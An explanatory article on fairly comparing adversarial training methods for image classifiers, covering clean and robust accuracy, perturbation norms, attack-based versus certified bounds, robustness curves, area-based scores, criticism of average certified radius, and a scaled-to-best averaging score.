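# Comparing adversarial training methods fairly when their clean accuracies differ

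## What do clean and robust accuracy measure?

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making image classifiers resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs very well can fail on nearly all of them after slight, well-chosen changes to the pixels. Adversarial training partly fixes this weakness by training the network on images altered in this way, but it usually also makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. Methods differ in the size of both effects, so it is often unclear which of two methods is better.

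Researchers usually describe such a network with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, which may change each image by no more than a fixed amount. The two can differ greatly. In a late-2020 edition of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, a network with ordinary training had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

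### How large is a small change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. An image x is a list of numbers (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The attacker succeeds if the classifier mislabels x + δ and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius.

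The size of δ depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it, so a radius means little unless the norm is also given. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Colour values run from 0 to 255 and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image up or down by at most 8 of the original steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its range if the others stay the same, which would exceed the ℓ∞ limit. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5.

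In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used radii that earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label should not change: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet's larger photographs. They also grant that resistance to changes within these radii is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any wider sense. A real-world attacker can also rotate the picture or change the lighting.

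### Training against the worst case

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed change to the image that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

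Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss responds to each value in the image, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the allowed radius if necessary, and repeats. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full size ε, which needs far less computation but gives a poorer approximation. Later methods change the loss, add training data, or aim to produce robust networks with fast single-step attacks.

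The radius sits inside the formula. Training at 16/255 is a different optimisation problem from training at 8/255, and it yields a different network.

### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Every error the attack finds is real, but a better attack might find more, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

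Stronger attacks give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% clean accuracy, against three attacks at a radius of 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% against FGSM to 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

This error distorts comparisons because its size varies from model to model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, robust accuracy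 under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but one, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower.

The drops were uneven enough to reverse rankings. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. For a model from a newer method, adversarial interpolation training, it fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The newer method led by more than 21 points on the published figures but trailed by more than seven when both models faced the same attack.

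RobustBench was created to address this problem. It runs AutoAttack on every entry at the same radius and excludes types of model that make attacks fail without being more robust, such as classifiers with random components or zero gradients. Its maintainers also add results from stronger attacks where they have them, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% by restarting the random-search attack thirty times. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

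Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof, or a guarantee at high statistical confidence, that no change within the radius alters the answer. An image without a certificate may still be safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The bound is often very loose, especially if the network was not trained with certification in mind. Deterministic certificates bound the network's output over the whole set of allowed changes. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and its guarantee covers that classifier, not the network underneath. RobustBench accepts certified models too, but its leaderboard still reports their accuracy under attack.

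When both bounds exist for the same model, they can confine its true robust accuracy to a narrow range. For a model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. Such cases are rare on harder images. We cannot rank two methods by comparing an attack result for one with a certificate for the other. If method X has 50% accuracy under attack and method Y has 45% certified accuracy, Y may well be more robust.

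### Robust accuracy already counts the clean mistakes

For a fixed radius, every test image belongs to exactly one of three groups. The model misclassifies images in the first group even when they are unchanged. It classifies unchanged images in the second group correctly, but at least one change within the radius makes it fail. It classifies images in the third group correctly under every change within the radius.

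The share of images in the opening group is the clean error, or one minus clean accuracy. The share that the model classifies correctly until attacked is the boundary error, so called because these images lie close to the line where the model switches from one label to another. An image that was wrong from the start also counts as a failure under attack, because the attacker is free to change nothing. Robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, is therefore the sum of the two:

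$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, stated this identity for classifiers with two labels and built a training method, TRADES, on the idea of weighting the two terms differently. The sorting argument works for any number of labels. For the network of Mądry and colleagues above, a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% add up to a robust error of 54.2%. (The boundary error here is itself a lower bound, because twenty-step PGD may have missed some vulnerable images.)

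In terms of accuracy, the identity is that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus boundary error. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a model with 56% clean accuracy cannot have 57% robust accuracy. Every clean mistake already lowers robust accuracy, and a score that adds the two accuracies counts that mistake twice. There may be good reasons to give clean mistakes this extra weight, since most images in use are not under attack, but robust accuracy does not omit them.

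Boundary error does not measure robustness separately from clean performance, because even a useless classifier can have a boundary error of zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive on successive intervals of width ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has a clean error of zero, but every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error of 50%. Its boundary error is zero because no change to the input changes its output, which is true of any constant classifier on any data. Its robust error is therefore 50%, the best attainable in this example.

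### One model at many radii, or a new model for each

Papers often plot accuracy against the perturbation radius, and two quite different experiments produce such plots.

One experiment trains a single network and attacks it at a range of radii, which gives a robustness curve that starts at the network's clean accuracy, where ε is zero. True robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, and their MNIST network, trained at 0.3, at radii above and below those values. Both networks did at least as well below their training radius as they did at that radius, and the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after it. The curve shows how one trained network performs against weaker and stronger attackers, and the curves of two networks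 may cross.

The other experiment trains a new network for each radius and tests it at that radius. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) compared a range of methods this way in *Make Some Noise*. Their own method, N-FGSM, adds strong random noise to each training image and then takes a single FGSM step. Its clean accuracy fell as the radius grew. On CIFAR-10, it was 80.6% at 8/255 and 63.2% at 16/255. The method still trained without collapse at two larger radii, with clean accuracy of 51.6% at 20/255 and 40.2% at 24/255. The published text does not repeat the dataset's name for these last two values, but they continue the CIFAR-10 series and cannot be from CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was already down to 37.9% at 16/255.

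Robust accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.3% over the same last step. Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives a boundary error of 31.0% at 20/255 and 24.9% at 24/255, so the boundary error improved while both accuracies got worse. The network trained for the larger radius classified fewer clean examples correctly, so an attack had fewer correct answers to change. Its accuracies were also getting closer to those of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which scores 10% clean and 10% robust at any radius on ten equally common classes.

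Readers of a comparison need to know both the training radius and the test radius. In the N-FGSM figures, the 20.6% robust accuracy at 20/255 belongs to a network with 51.6% clean accuracy. Someone who confused the two designs and read these figures as a robustness curve might attribute it to the network with 80.6% clean accuracy. The training radius also need not equal the test radius. When de Jorge and colleagues kept the test radius at 8/255 and enlarged the training radius, the robust accuracy of GradAlign, a single-step method with an added penalty on the gradients, rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, and its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%.

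### Two methods and no winner

Suppose that methods A and B each train one network for a radius of 8/255 and another for 16/255, and that we test each network with the same attack at the radius it was trained for. The figures are invented but close to what real methods produce.

| Method | Radius (training and test) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
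| A | 8/255 | 86% | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| B | 8/255 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| A | 16/255 | 70% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 16/255 | 56% | 24% | 44% | 32% |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A has higher clean accuracy and B has higher robust accuracy at both radii, so neither dominates at either radius. B's robust accuracy already counts its extra clean mistakes as errors. At 16/255, B's clean accuracy is 14 points lower than A's, but the attack reduces B's accuracy by 18 points less, so B's robust accuracy is 4 points higher.

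Anybody who cares only about accuracy on attacked images can choose B. For everybody else, the choice depends on how many points of clean accuracy they would give up for one point of robust accuracy. Choosing B over A loses 1.5 clean points for each robust point gained at 8/255, and 3.5 at 16/255. Somebody willing to give up two would therefore choose B at 8/255 and A at 16/255. To name one overall winner, they would also have to decide how much each radius matters.

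## Does the ranking depend on the perturbation radius?

In the example above, method B had higher robust accuracy than method A at both radii, but the ranking of real models often changes with the radius. One model may be more robust than another against small perturbations and less robust against large ones, so a ranking from a single radius may hold only near that radius.

### From one radius to a curve

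The ranking of two models changes where their robustness curves cross. The term "robustness curve" comes from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which plots error instead of accuracy, so its curves rise where accuracy curves fall. Subtracting either curve from 100% gives the other.

The curve also shows how far the test images are from being misclassified. An image's distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, or zero if the model already does. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. A single test at 8/255 therefore counts an image with a distance of 9/255 the same as one with a distance of 30/255.

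A model has a separate curve for each norm. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, every point is exactly ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the ℓ2 curve falls from top to bottom at that radius, while the ℓ∞ curve falls in several steps.

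### How two classifiers change places

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives a small example with two classifiers that both label every unmodified point correctly. One has a smooth boundary between the classes and the other has a wavy one. At radius ε, the smooth classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% and the wavy one has 100%. At 2ε, the smooth classifier still has 50% but the wavy one has 0%, so an evaluator can make either classifier look far better by choosing the radius.

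They also proved that the ranking can change with the radius in any pattern. For any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second.

A simplified version of their construction needs only seven inputs on a number line. Classifier L labels everything below −4 negative and everything else positive, and classifier R does the same with its threshold at +4. Three negative inputs lie below −4, at distances of 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 from it. Four positive inputs lie above +4, at distances of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 from it. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. An attacker with a radius of 4 or less can push only the negative inputs across L's threshold and only the positive inputs across R's. At radii of 1, 2,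 3 and 4, L makes 1, 1, 3 and 3 mistakes, and R makes 0, 2, 2 and 4. The classifier with fewer mistakes changes each time the radius increases, and adding inputs at greater distances would produce more changes.

The main text states the result for any two disjoint sets, but the proof covers only finite sets and could not extend to all infinite ones. For example, two decreasing curves cannot swap order every time the radius switches between a rational and an irrational number. This hardly matters in practice, since nobody tests at infinitely many radii. A more important limit is that the theorem only proves that such data exist, so whether published models behave this way has to be tested empirically.

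Risse and colleagues tested it on five small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 that other researchers had released. Their table gives robust errors under PGD, which convert to these accuracies:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound of the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
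| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255. At 8/255 it is the worst of the four robust methods, though only by one point. The table gives good evidence that a ranking at 1/255 may not hold at 4/255, but little about which training method is better in general, because the networks were optimised for different threat models. Few readers at the time could have checked other models for the same effect, because of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one radius and five at a handful.

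A single test radius can also become a target for training. The curve changed slope at about the training radius for networks trained with margin regularisation on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Risse and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, in which training moves the decision boundary just far enough to pass the test at that radius.

### Thirty published models at ten radii

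In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They evaluated 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. Most of the models came from RobustBench. To see how stable the rankings were, they ran AutoAttack at ten radii and ranked the models at each one.

Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the radius varied. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 models moved at least two places.

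Rank changes can make small differences look large. With 1,000 images, each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points of robust accuracy, which is the gap between two of the ImageNet models at the usual radius of 4/255 (54.1% and 54.0%). Two such models may swap places without differing meaningfully. How much the ranking changes also depends on the range of radii, since at very large radii most accuracies are near zero and the order depends on a few images.

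Some of the reversals are much too large for this explanation. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy, and a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. At a large enough radius, the second network had the higher robust accuracy.

For ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues show only one pair of models whose order reverses beyond the usual radius, two ImageNet models with accuracies of 54.1% and 45.3% at 4/255. But ℓ∞ curves cross more often than this one example suggests, because a single swap would change the rank of only two models, and all ten changed rank. Scionis and colleagues also estimated the area under each curve. The model with 54.1%, the best at 4/255, came fourth by area, behind a model with 51.3% at 4/255. A curve that is lower at one radius but encloses more area must be higher at some other radius, so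 these two curves also cross.

They computed the areas with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification. These attacks estimate every image's distance, and therefore the whole curve, without a separate attack at each radius. For each norm they combined three or four such attacks, with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels, and allowed about 12,000 passes through the network per image. On 13 models not used to choose the combination, its estimated ℓ∞ curves were at least as tight as AutoAttack's for 10 models, and its ℓ2 curves for 12. All the attacks use gradients, so the combination would overestimate the robustness of a model whose gradients are masked or distorted.

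### An area needs a cut-off

If the ranking depends on the radius, averaging over all radii seems natural. The area under the robustness curve does this, and Scionis and colleagues base their Defense Optimality Index on it. The index is meant to avoid the choice of a reference radius.

An area has to stop somewhere, though. Suppose that models P and Q have the following robustness curves, with invented figures:

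| Radius | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 78% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 5% | 18% |

We can estimate the area with trapezoids, joining neighbouring points with straight lines and counting the radius in units of 1/255. Up to 8/255, P's area is

$$4 \times \frac{90+60}{2} + 4 \times \frac{60+30}{2} = 480$$

and Q's is 276 + 200 = 476. P wins narrowly, even though Q is ten points more robust at 8/255 itself, because P's lead on clean and barely changed images makes up for it. Extending the area to 16/255 adds 140 to P and 232 to Q, for totals of 620 and 708. Q now wins by a wide margin. On the straight-line estimate, the order changes at a cut-off of about 8.4/255. The researcher no longer has to choose a test radius, but the choice of cut-off decides the winner in the same way.

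Dividing each area by the cut-off gives an average accuracy, which is 60.0% for P and 59.5% for Q at a cut-off of 8/255. These are the accuracies we would expect against an attacker whose radius is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8/255. Moving the cut-off to 16/255 assumes an attacker who uses a radius above 8/255 half the time. Either assumption might suit some application, but a researcher needs a reason for choosing it.

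The areas also depend on the straight lines drawn between tested radii, where we know only that the curves do not rise. P's area up to 16/255 could be between 400 and 840 and Q's between 544 and 872, so four points do not establish that Q has the larger area, even though its lead seemed large. Researchers can narrow these ranges by testing at more radii or by using minimum-norm attacks.

The distances between images with different labels are a good reason not to use one cut-off for every dataset, but they do not determine a cut-off for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues measured these distances in ℓ∞. The closest pair is 0.88 apart in MNIST, 0.27 (about 69/255) among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and only 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. Once the radius reaches half the distance between two such images, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can label both correctly.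 For the traffic signs, this first happens at about 9/255. For CIFAR-10, it first happens at about 34/255, far above the usual 8/255, and only for the closest pair.

Scionis and colleagues instead integrate up to the radius at which their attacks have succeeded on every test image against every model in the comparison. This rule is definite, but it gives weight to radii far beyond those the models were trained for, and the cut-off can move when someone adds a model. They warn that the area under the curve does not show whether a model's strength lies at small or large radii, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

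### Average certified radius is also an area

Research on certified robustness has for years used the average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, usually without calling it an area. An image's certified radius is the largest radius within which the model's correct answer is certified not to change, or zero if the model misclassifies the image. The average is taken over the test set.

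To see that this is an area, write $R_i$ for the certified radius of image $i$. It is the length of the interval of radii from 0 to $R_i$, over which the image counts as certified. Averaging over all $n$ images gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \;=\; \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R_i > \varepsilon]\, d\varepsilon$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The quantity inside the integral is certified accuracy at radius ε, so the average certified radius equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. With three images whose certified radii are 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, the average is 0.5. The curve stands at two thirds up to 0.5 and at one third from there to 1, which also gives an area of 0.5. By the same argument, the area under an ordinary robustness curve is the average distance of the test images from a mistake.

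Published figures fit the identity that average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists one CIFAR-10 model's certified accuracy at radii spaced 0.25 apart. The trapezoidal rule gives an area of 0.564, and the reported average certified radius is 0.562.

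Their paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the most thorough criticism of the measure. They ask researchers to stop using it for randomised smoothing. To follow the criticism, we need to know where the radii come from. In randomised smoothing, a base network votes on many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose that the winning label has probability p on a noisy copy, with p above one half. The vote's answer then cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

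$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Nobody knows p exactly. The certifier draws N noisy copies and uses a lower bound on p that is valid with probability at least 1 − α. Even if all N copies get the same label, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/N}$. With the usual values, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ.

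### A high score for a constant classifier

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier which always gives the same label can have an average certified radius above any chosen value if N is large enough. With K classes, the most common class contains at least 1/K of the images. The constant classifier labels all of these correctly, and its votes are unanimous. Its average certified radius is therefore at least

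$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right)$$

As N grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and the whole expression grows without limit.

A constant classifier's score grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies per image. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual N, it would score about 0.38. Every network they tested at σ = 1 scored higher, the lowest being 0.534. To reach an average of 1, the constant classifier would need about 10²⁴ noisy copies per image. The theorem reveals a flaw in the measure, but a constant classifier would not top a CIFAR-10 table with any practical number of copies.

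With two equally common classes, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right on half the images, with a classifier that gets 90% of the noisy copies right for every image. They use σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | 90% right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
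| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of copies grows, although both classifiers stay the same. The margins at 100 and 200 copies are tiny, but beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. At the usual 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9 and the other scores about 1.3.

These curves cross, like the ones above. At 100,000 copies, the rival has 100% certified accuracy up to a radius of about 1.3 and none beyond it. The constant classifier has 50% up to 3.8. The rival is clearly better against an attacker with a radius of 1. The constant classifier is ahead only when the area under the curves extends well past a radius of 2, and the number of noisy copies determines how far it extends.

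### Gains on easy images

The certified radius rises very steeply as p approaches 1. Its slope is about 2.6σ at p = 0.6, 37σ at p = 0.99 and 300σ at p = 0.999, and Sun and colleagues note that it eventually exceeds 1,000σ. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 for an easy image (one with p close to 1) adds as much to the total as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.49 for a hard image (one with p below one half) adds nothing, because the vote still goes to a wrong label.

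This steepness matters because the newer methods did not improve all CIFAR-10 images together. Compared with plain training on noisy images, they left more images with p near 1 but also more with p near 0. At σ = 0.5, plain noise training gave 68.7% clean accuracy and an average certified radius of 0.562. CAT-RS, which had the highest average certified radius of the earlier methods, gave 62.3% and 0.757. Sun and colleagues also compared the gradients from easy and hard images, as a rough guide to how much each kind influences training. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for plain noise training and 4.28 for CAT-RS. The ratio does not follow average certified radius exactly, since Consistency had a higher radius than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio, 0.78 against 1.00.

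The choice of measure seems to have influenced which methods researchers called the best. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 general-purpose papers on randomised smoothing, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten used a customised base model and claimed state-of-the-art results, and eight of those ten reported average certified radius. Seven made their claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius, so the claim rested on the average.

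They then tried to reproduce the progress by deliberately neglecting hard images. They trained with plain noise for 60 or 70 epochs, then discarded every training image with an estimated p below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. They sampled the remaining images more often the larger their certified radii. They also searched for noise that still made the network misclassify images, so that easy images would keep affecting the training. At σ = 1, the cut left only 58% of the images for training.

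The resulting networks had the highest average certified radius in the CIFAR-10 comparison at all three noise levels. At σ = 1 the lead was clear, 0.844 against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25 the radii were 0.564 against 0.562, and the networks' mean over three repeated runs was only 0.561, so that lead may be chance. On ImageNet, a similar procedure achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over plain noise training.

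The experiment shows that neglecting hard images can produce a record score, but not that earlier progress was not real. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1, the new network had 38.9% certified accuracy and plain noise training had 23.7%, which is a real gain for anyone concerned with that radius. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the field has made progress. Discarding hard images was also not always harmful. At σ = 0.25, that step alone lowered clean accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.2% and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius reported.

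### Which faults come from smoothing, and which from the area?

Three of these faults are specific to randomised smoothing. The score depends on N and α, which are properties of the certification, not the model. It also depends on σ, which sets the scale of all the radii. And it gives enormous weight to small gains in p near 1, because of the shape of the normal distribution. The area under an ordinary robustness curve has none of these problems. Its counterpart to N is attack effort, but more effort can only shorten the measured distances, so it cannot raise a model's score.

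The problem with constant classifiers affects every area that has no cut-off. With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has 10% accuracy at every radius, so its area up to 16/255 is 160, far below P's 620 in the example above. But its area keeps growing by 10 with each additional 1/255 of radius, while P's stops growing once P's accuracy reaches zero. If P's curve falls in a straight line to zero at 24/255, its final area is 640, and the constant classifier passes it once the cut-off exceeds 64/255. A sensible cut-off prevents this, which is another reason why choosing one is unavoidable.

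Every area also lets gains on robust images offset losses on vulnerable ones. Raising one image's distance from 8/255 to 16/255 adds as much as raising two images' distances from 0 to 4/255. In face recognition, those two images might show people whom the model had failed to recognise at all. A cut-off at 8/255 would exclude the gain from the first change, but it would still allow gains to offset losses in this way at smaller radii.

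### Earlier scores that add another ingredient

The adversarial hypervolume, introduced in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024), measures the area under a curve of confidence, rather than accuracy, against perturbation radius. At each of ten radii up to a cut-off, an attack looks for the change that most reduces the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of its closest competitor. The score averages the remaining gaps, counting a gap as zero where the model is wrong. It can separate models with equal accuracy, but it can also rise because a model has become more confident. When Guo and colleagues left synthetic images out of their training data, the ℓ∞ score rose from 0.462 to 0.563, while robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8%. They attribute this to overconfidence and recommend reading both numbers.

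Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) proposed the accuracy-robustness trade-off (ART) score in *Adaptive Certified Training*. To compute it, they cap each certified radius at a chosen maximum, divide the average by that maximum, multiply by clean accuracy and take the square root. They point out that rescaling the radii cannot change the order of the methods. The choice of cap can still affect the order because it determines which radii count in full.

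The ART score also gives clean accuracy extra weight, since the area already includes it as the curve's starting point. If we treat the curves of P and Q as certified and cap the radius at 16/255, P scores about 0.591 and Q about 0.587, so P ranks higher even though Q has the larger area at that cut-off. With a cap of 17/255, Q would rank higher if its accuracy there were still above 14%.

### Comparing at every radius

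Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for the average certified radius. When N and α are fixed, they would report the best certified accuracy over all values of σ at each of a range of radii. The resulting curve combines results from different models, and it shows what a training method can achieve for somebody who knows the radius in advance. Their own method reaches 76.6% at radius 0 with σ = 0.25 and 38.9% at radius 1 with σ = 0.5, but the network that reaches 76.6% has zero certified accuracy at radius 1.

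When N and α vary, they would publish the distribution of p over the test images, estimated with a large N. Anyone can then compute the certified accuracy for another budget without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, α = 0.01 and only 100 noisy copies requires p to be at least 0.81. For their own model, 31.6% of the images meet that requirement, which is therefore the expected certified accuracy.

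This proposal applies dominance to a whole curve, so one model is better than another only if it has the larger share of images above p at every threshold p from 0.5 to 1. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than the earlier method SmoothMix by this rule. The new network is not better than either, despite its record average, because at every threshold below 0.75 it has the smallest share of images above the threshold. The rule also gives no winner between P and Q, because P is more robust at radii below 4/255 and Q is more robust above it. A user who knows roughly what radius to expect can still choose between them.

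## How does scaling to the best method work?

Comparing methods at every radius often produces no winner, as with P and Q. Researchers who want a single number have to average over settings, where a setting is one combination of dataset, architecture and radius. To compute the scaled-to-best score, they divide each accuracy by the highest accuracy that any method in the comparison pool reaches in the same setting, then average the ratios.

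### Why not average the raw accuracies?

Accuracies vary a great deal between settings, whatever the method. For example, the clean accuracy of N-FGSM roughly halved when the radius rose from 8/255 to 24/255. Accuracy also depends on the architecture. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained many architectures with PGD at 8/255, and on CIFAR-10 a small transformer reached 77.8% clean accuracy while a much larger one reached 87.85%.

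Gaps between methods, in percentage points, tend to be wider where accuracies are high, so the easy settings can dominate a raw average. Suppose method U has robust accuracies of 55% at a small radius and 20% at a large one, and method V has 50% and 24%. U has the higher raw average, at 37.5% to V's 37%. But U's lead at the small radius is a tenth of V's accuracy there, while V's lead at the large radius is a fifth of U's. Scaling divides each accuracy by the best value at that radius. This gives U ratios of 1 and 0.833, with a mean of 0.917, and V ratios of 0.909 and 1, with a mean of 0.955, so V ranks first.

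This argument assumes that proportions matter more than points, which is debatable. One point of accuracy is the same number of images at every radius, and a raw average is easy to interpret as the accuracy we would expect in a setting drawn at random. A raw average also doesn't always favour the easy settings. The clean accuracies of methods A and B differ by 6 points at 8/255 and by 14 at 16/255, so the harder setting has more influence on the comparison of their raw averages.

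### The formula, and its result for A and B

Write $C_{m,s}$ and $R_{m,s}$ for the clean and robust accuracy of method $m$ in setting $s$, $M$ for the comparison pool and $S$ for the set of settings. The score is

$$\text{score}(m)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C_{m,s}}{\max_{k\in M}C_{k,s}}+\frac{R_{m,s}}{\max_{k\in M}R_{k,s}}\right)$$

The two accuracies count equally within a setting, and all settings count equally. If every architecture has results at the same radii, the order of averaging over radii and architectures doesn't matter. Otherwise, an architecture with results at four radii counts four times as much as one with a single result, unless we average within each architecture first.

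For methods A and B, the highest accuracies at 8/255 are 86% clean and 50% robust. At 16/255 they are 70% and 24%. The ratios are:

| Method | Radius | Clean ratio | Robust ratio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/255 | 86/86 = 1 | 46/50 = 0.920 | 0.960 |
| B | 8/255 | 80/86 = 0.930 | 50/50 = 1 | 0.965 |
| A | 16/255 | 70/70 = 1 | 20/24 = 0.833 | 0.917 |
| B | 16/255 | 56/70 = 0.800 | 24/24 = 1 | 0.900 |

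Averaging over the two radii gives A a score of 0.938 and B a score of 0.933. This means that A reaches, on average, 93.8% of the best accuracy in the pool. The score is not an accuracy on any set of images. The reference is not a real model, since no method in the pool has both 86% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy.

At 8/255, a clean point adds 1/86 to the sum and a robust point adds 1/50, so one robust point counts as much as 86/50 = 1.72 clean points. Choosing B over A loses only 1.5 clean points for each robust point gained, so B wins. At 16/255, one robust point counts as much as 70/24 = 2.92 clean points, but choosing B loses 3.5 clean points for each robust point gained, so A wins. The weights 1.72 and 2.92 follow from the best accuracies in the pool rather than from anyone's choice.

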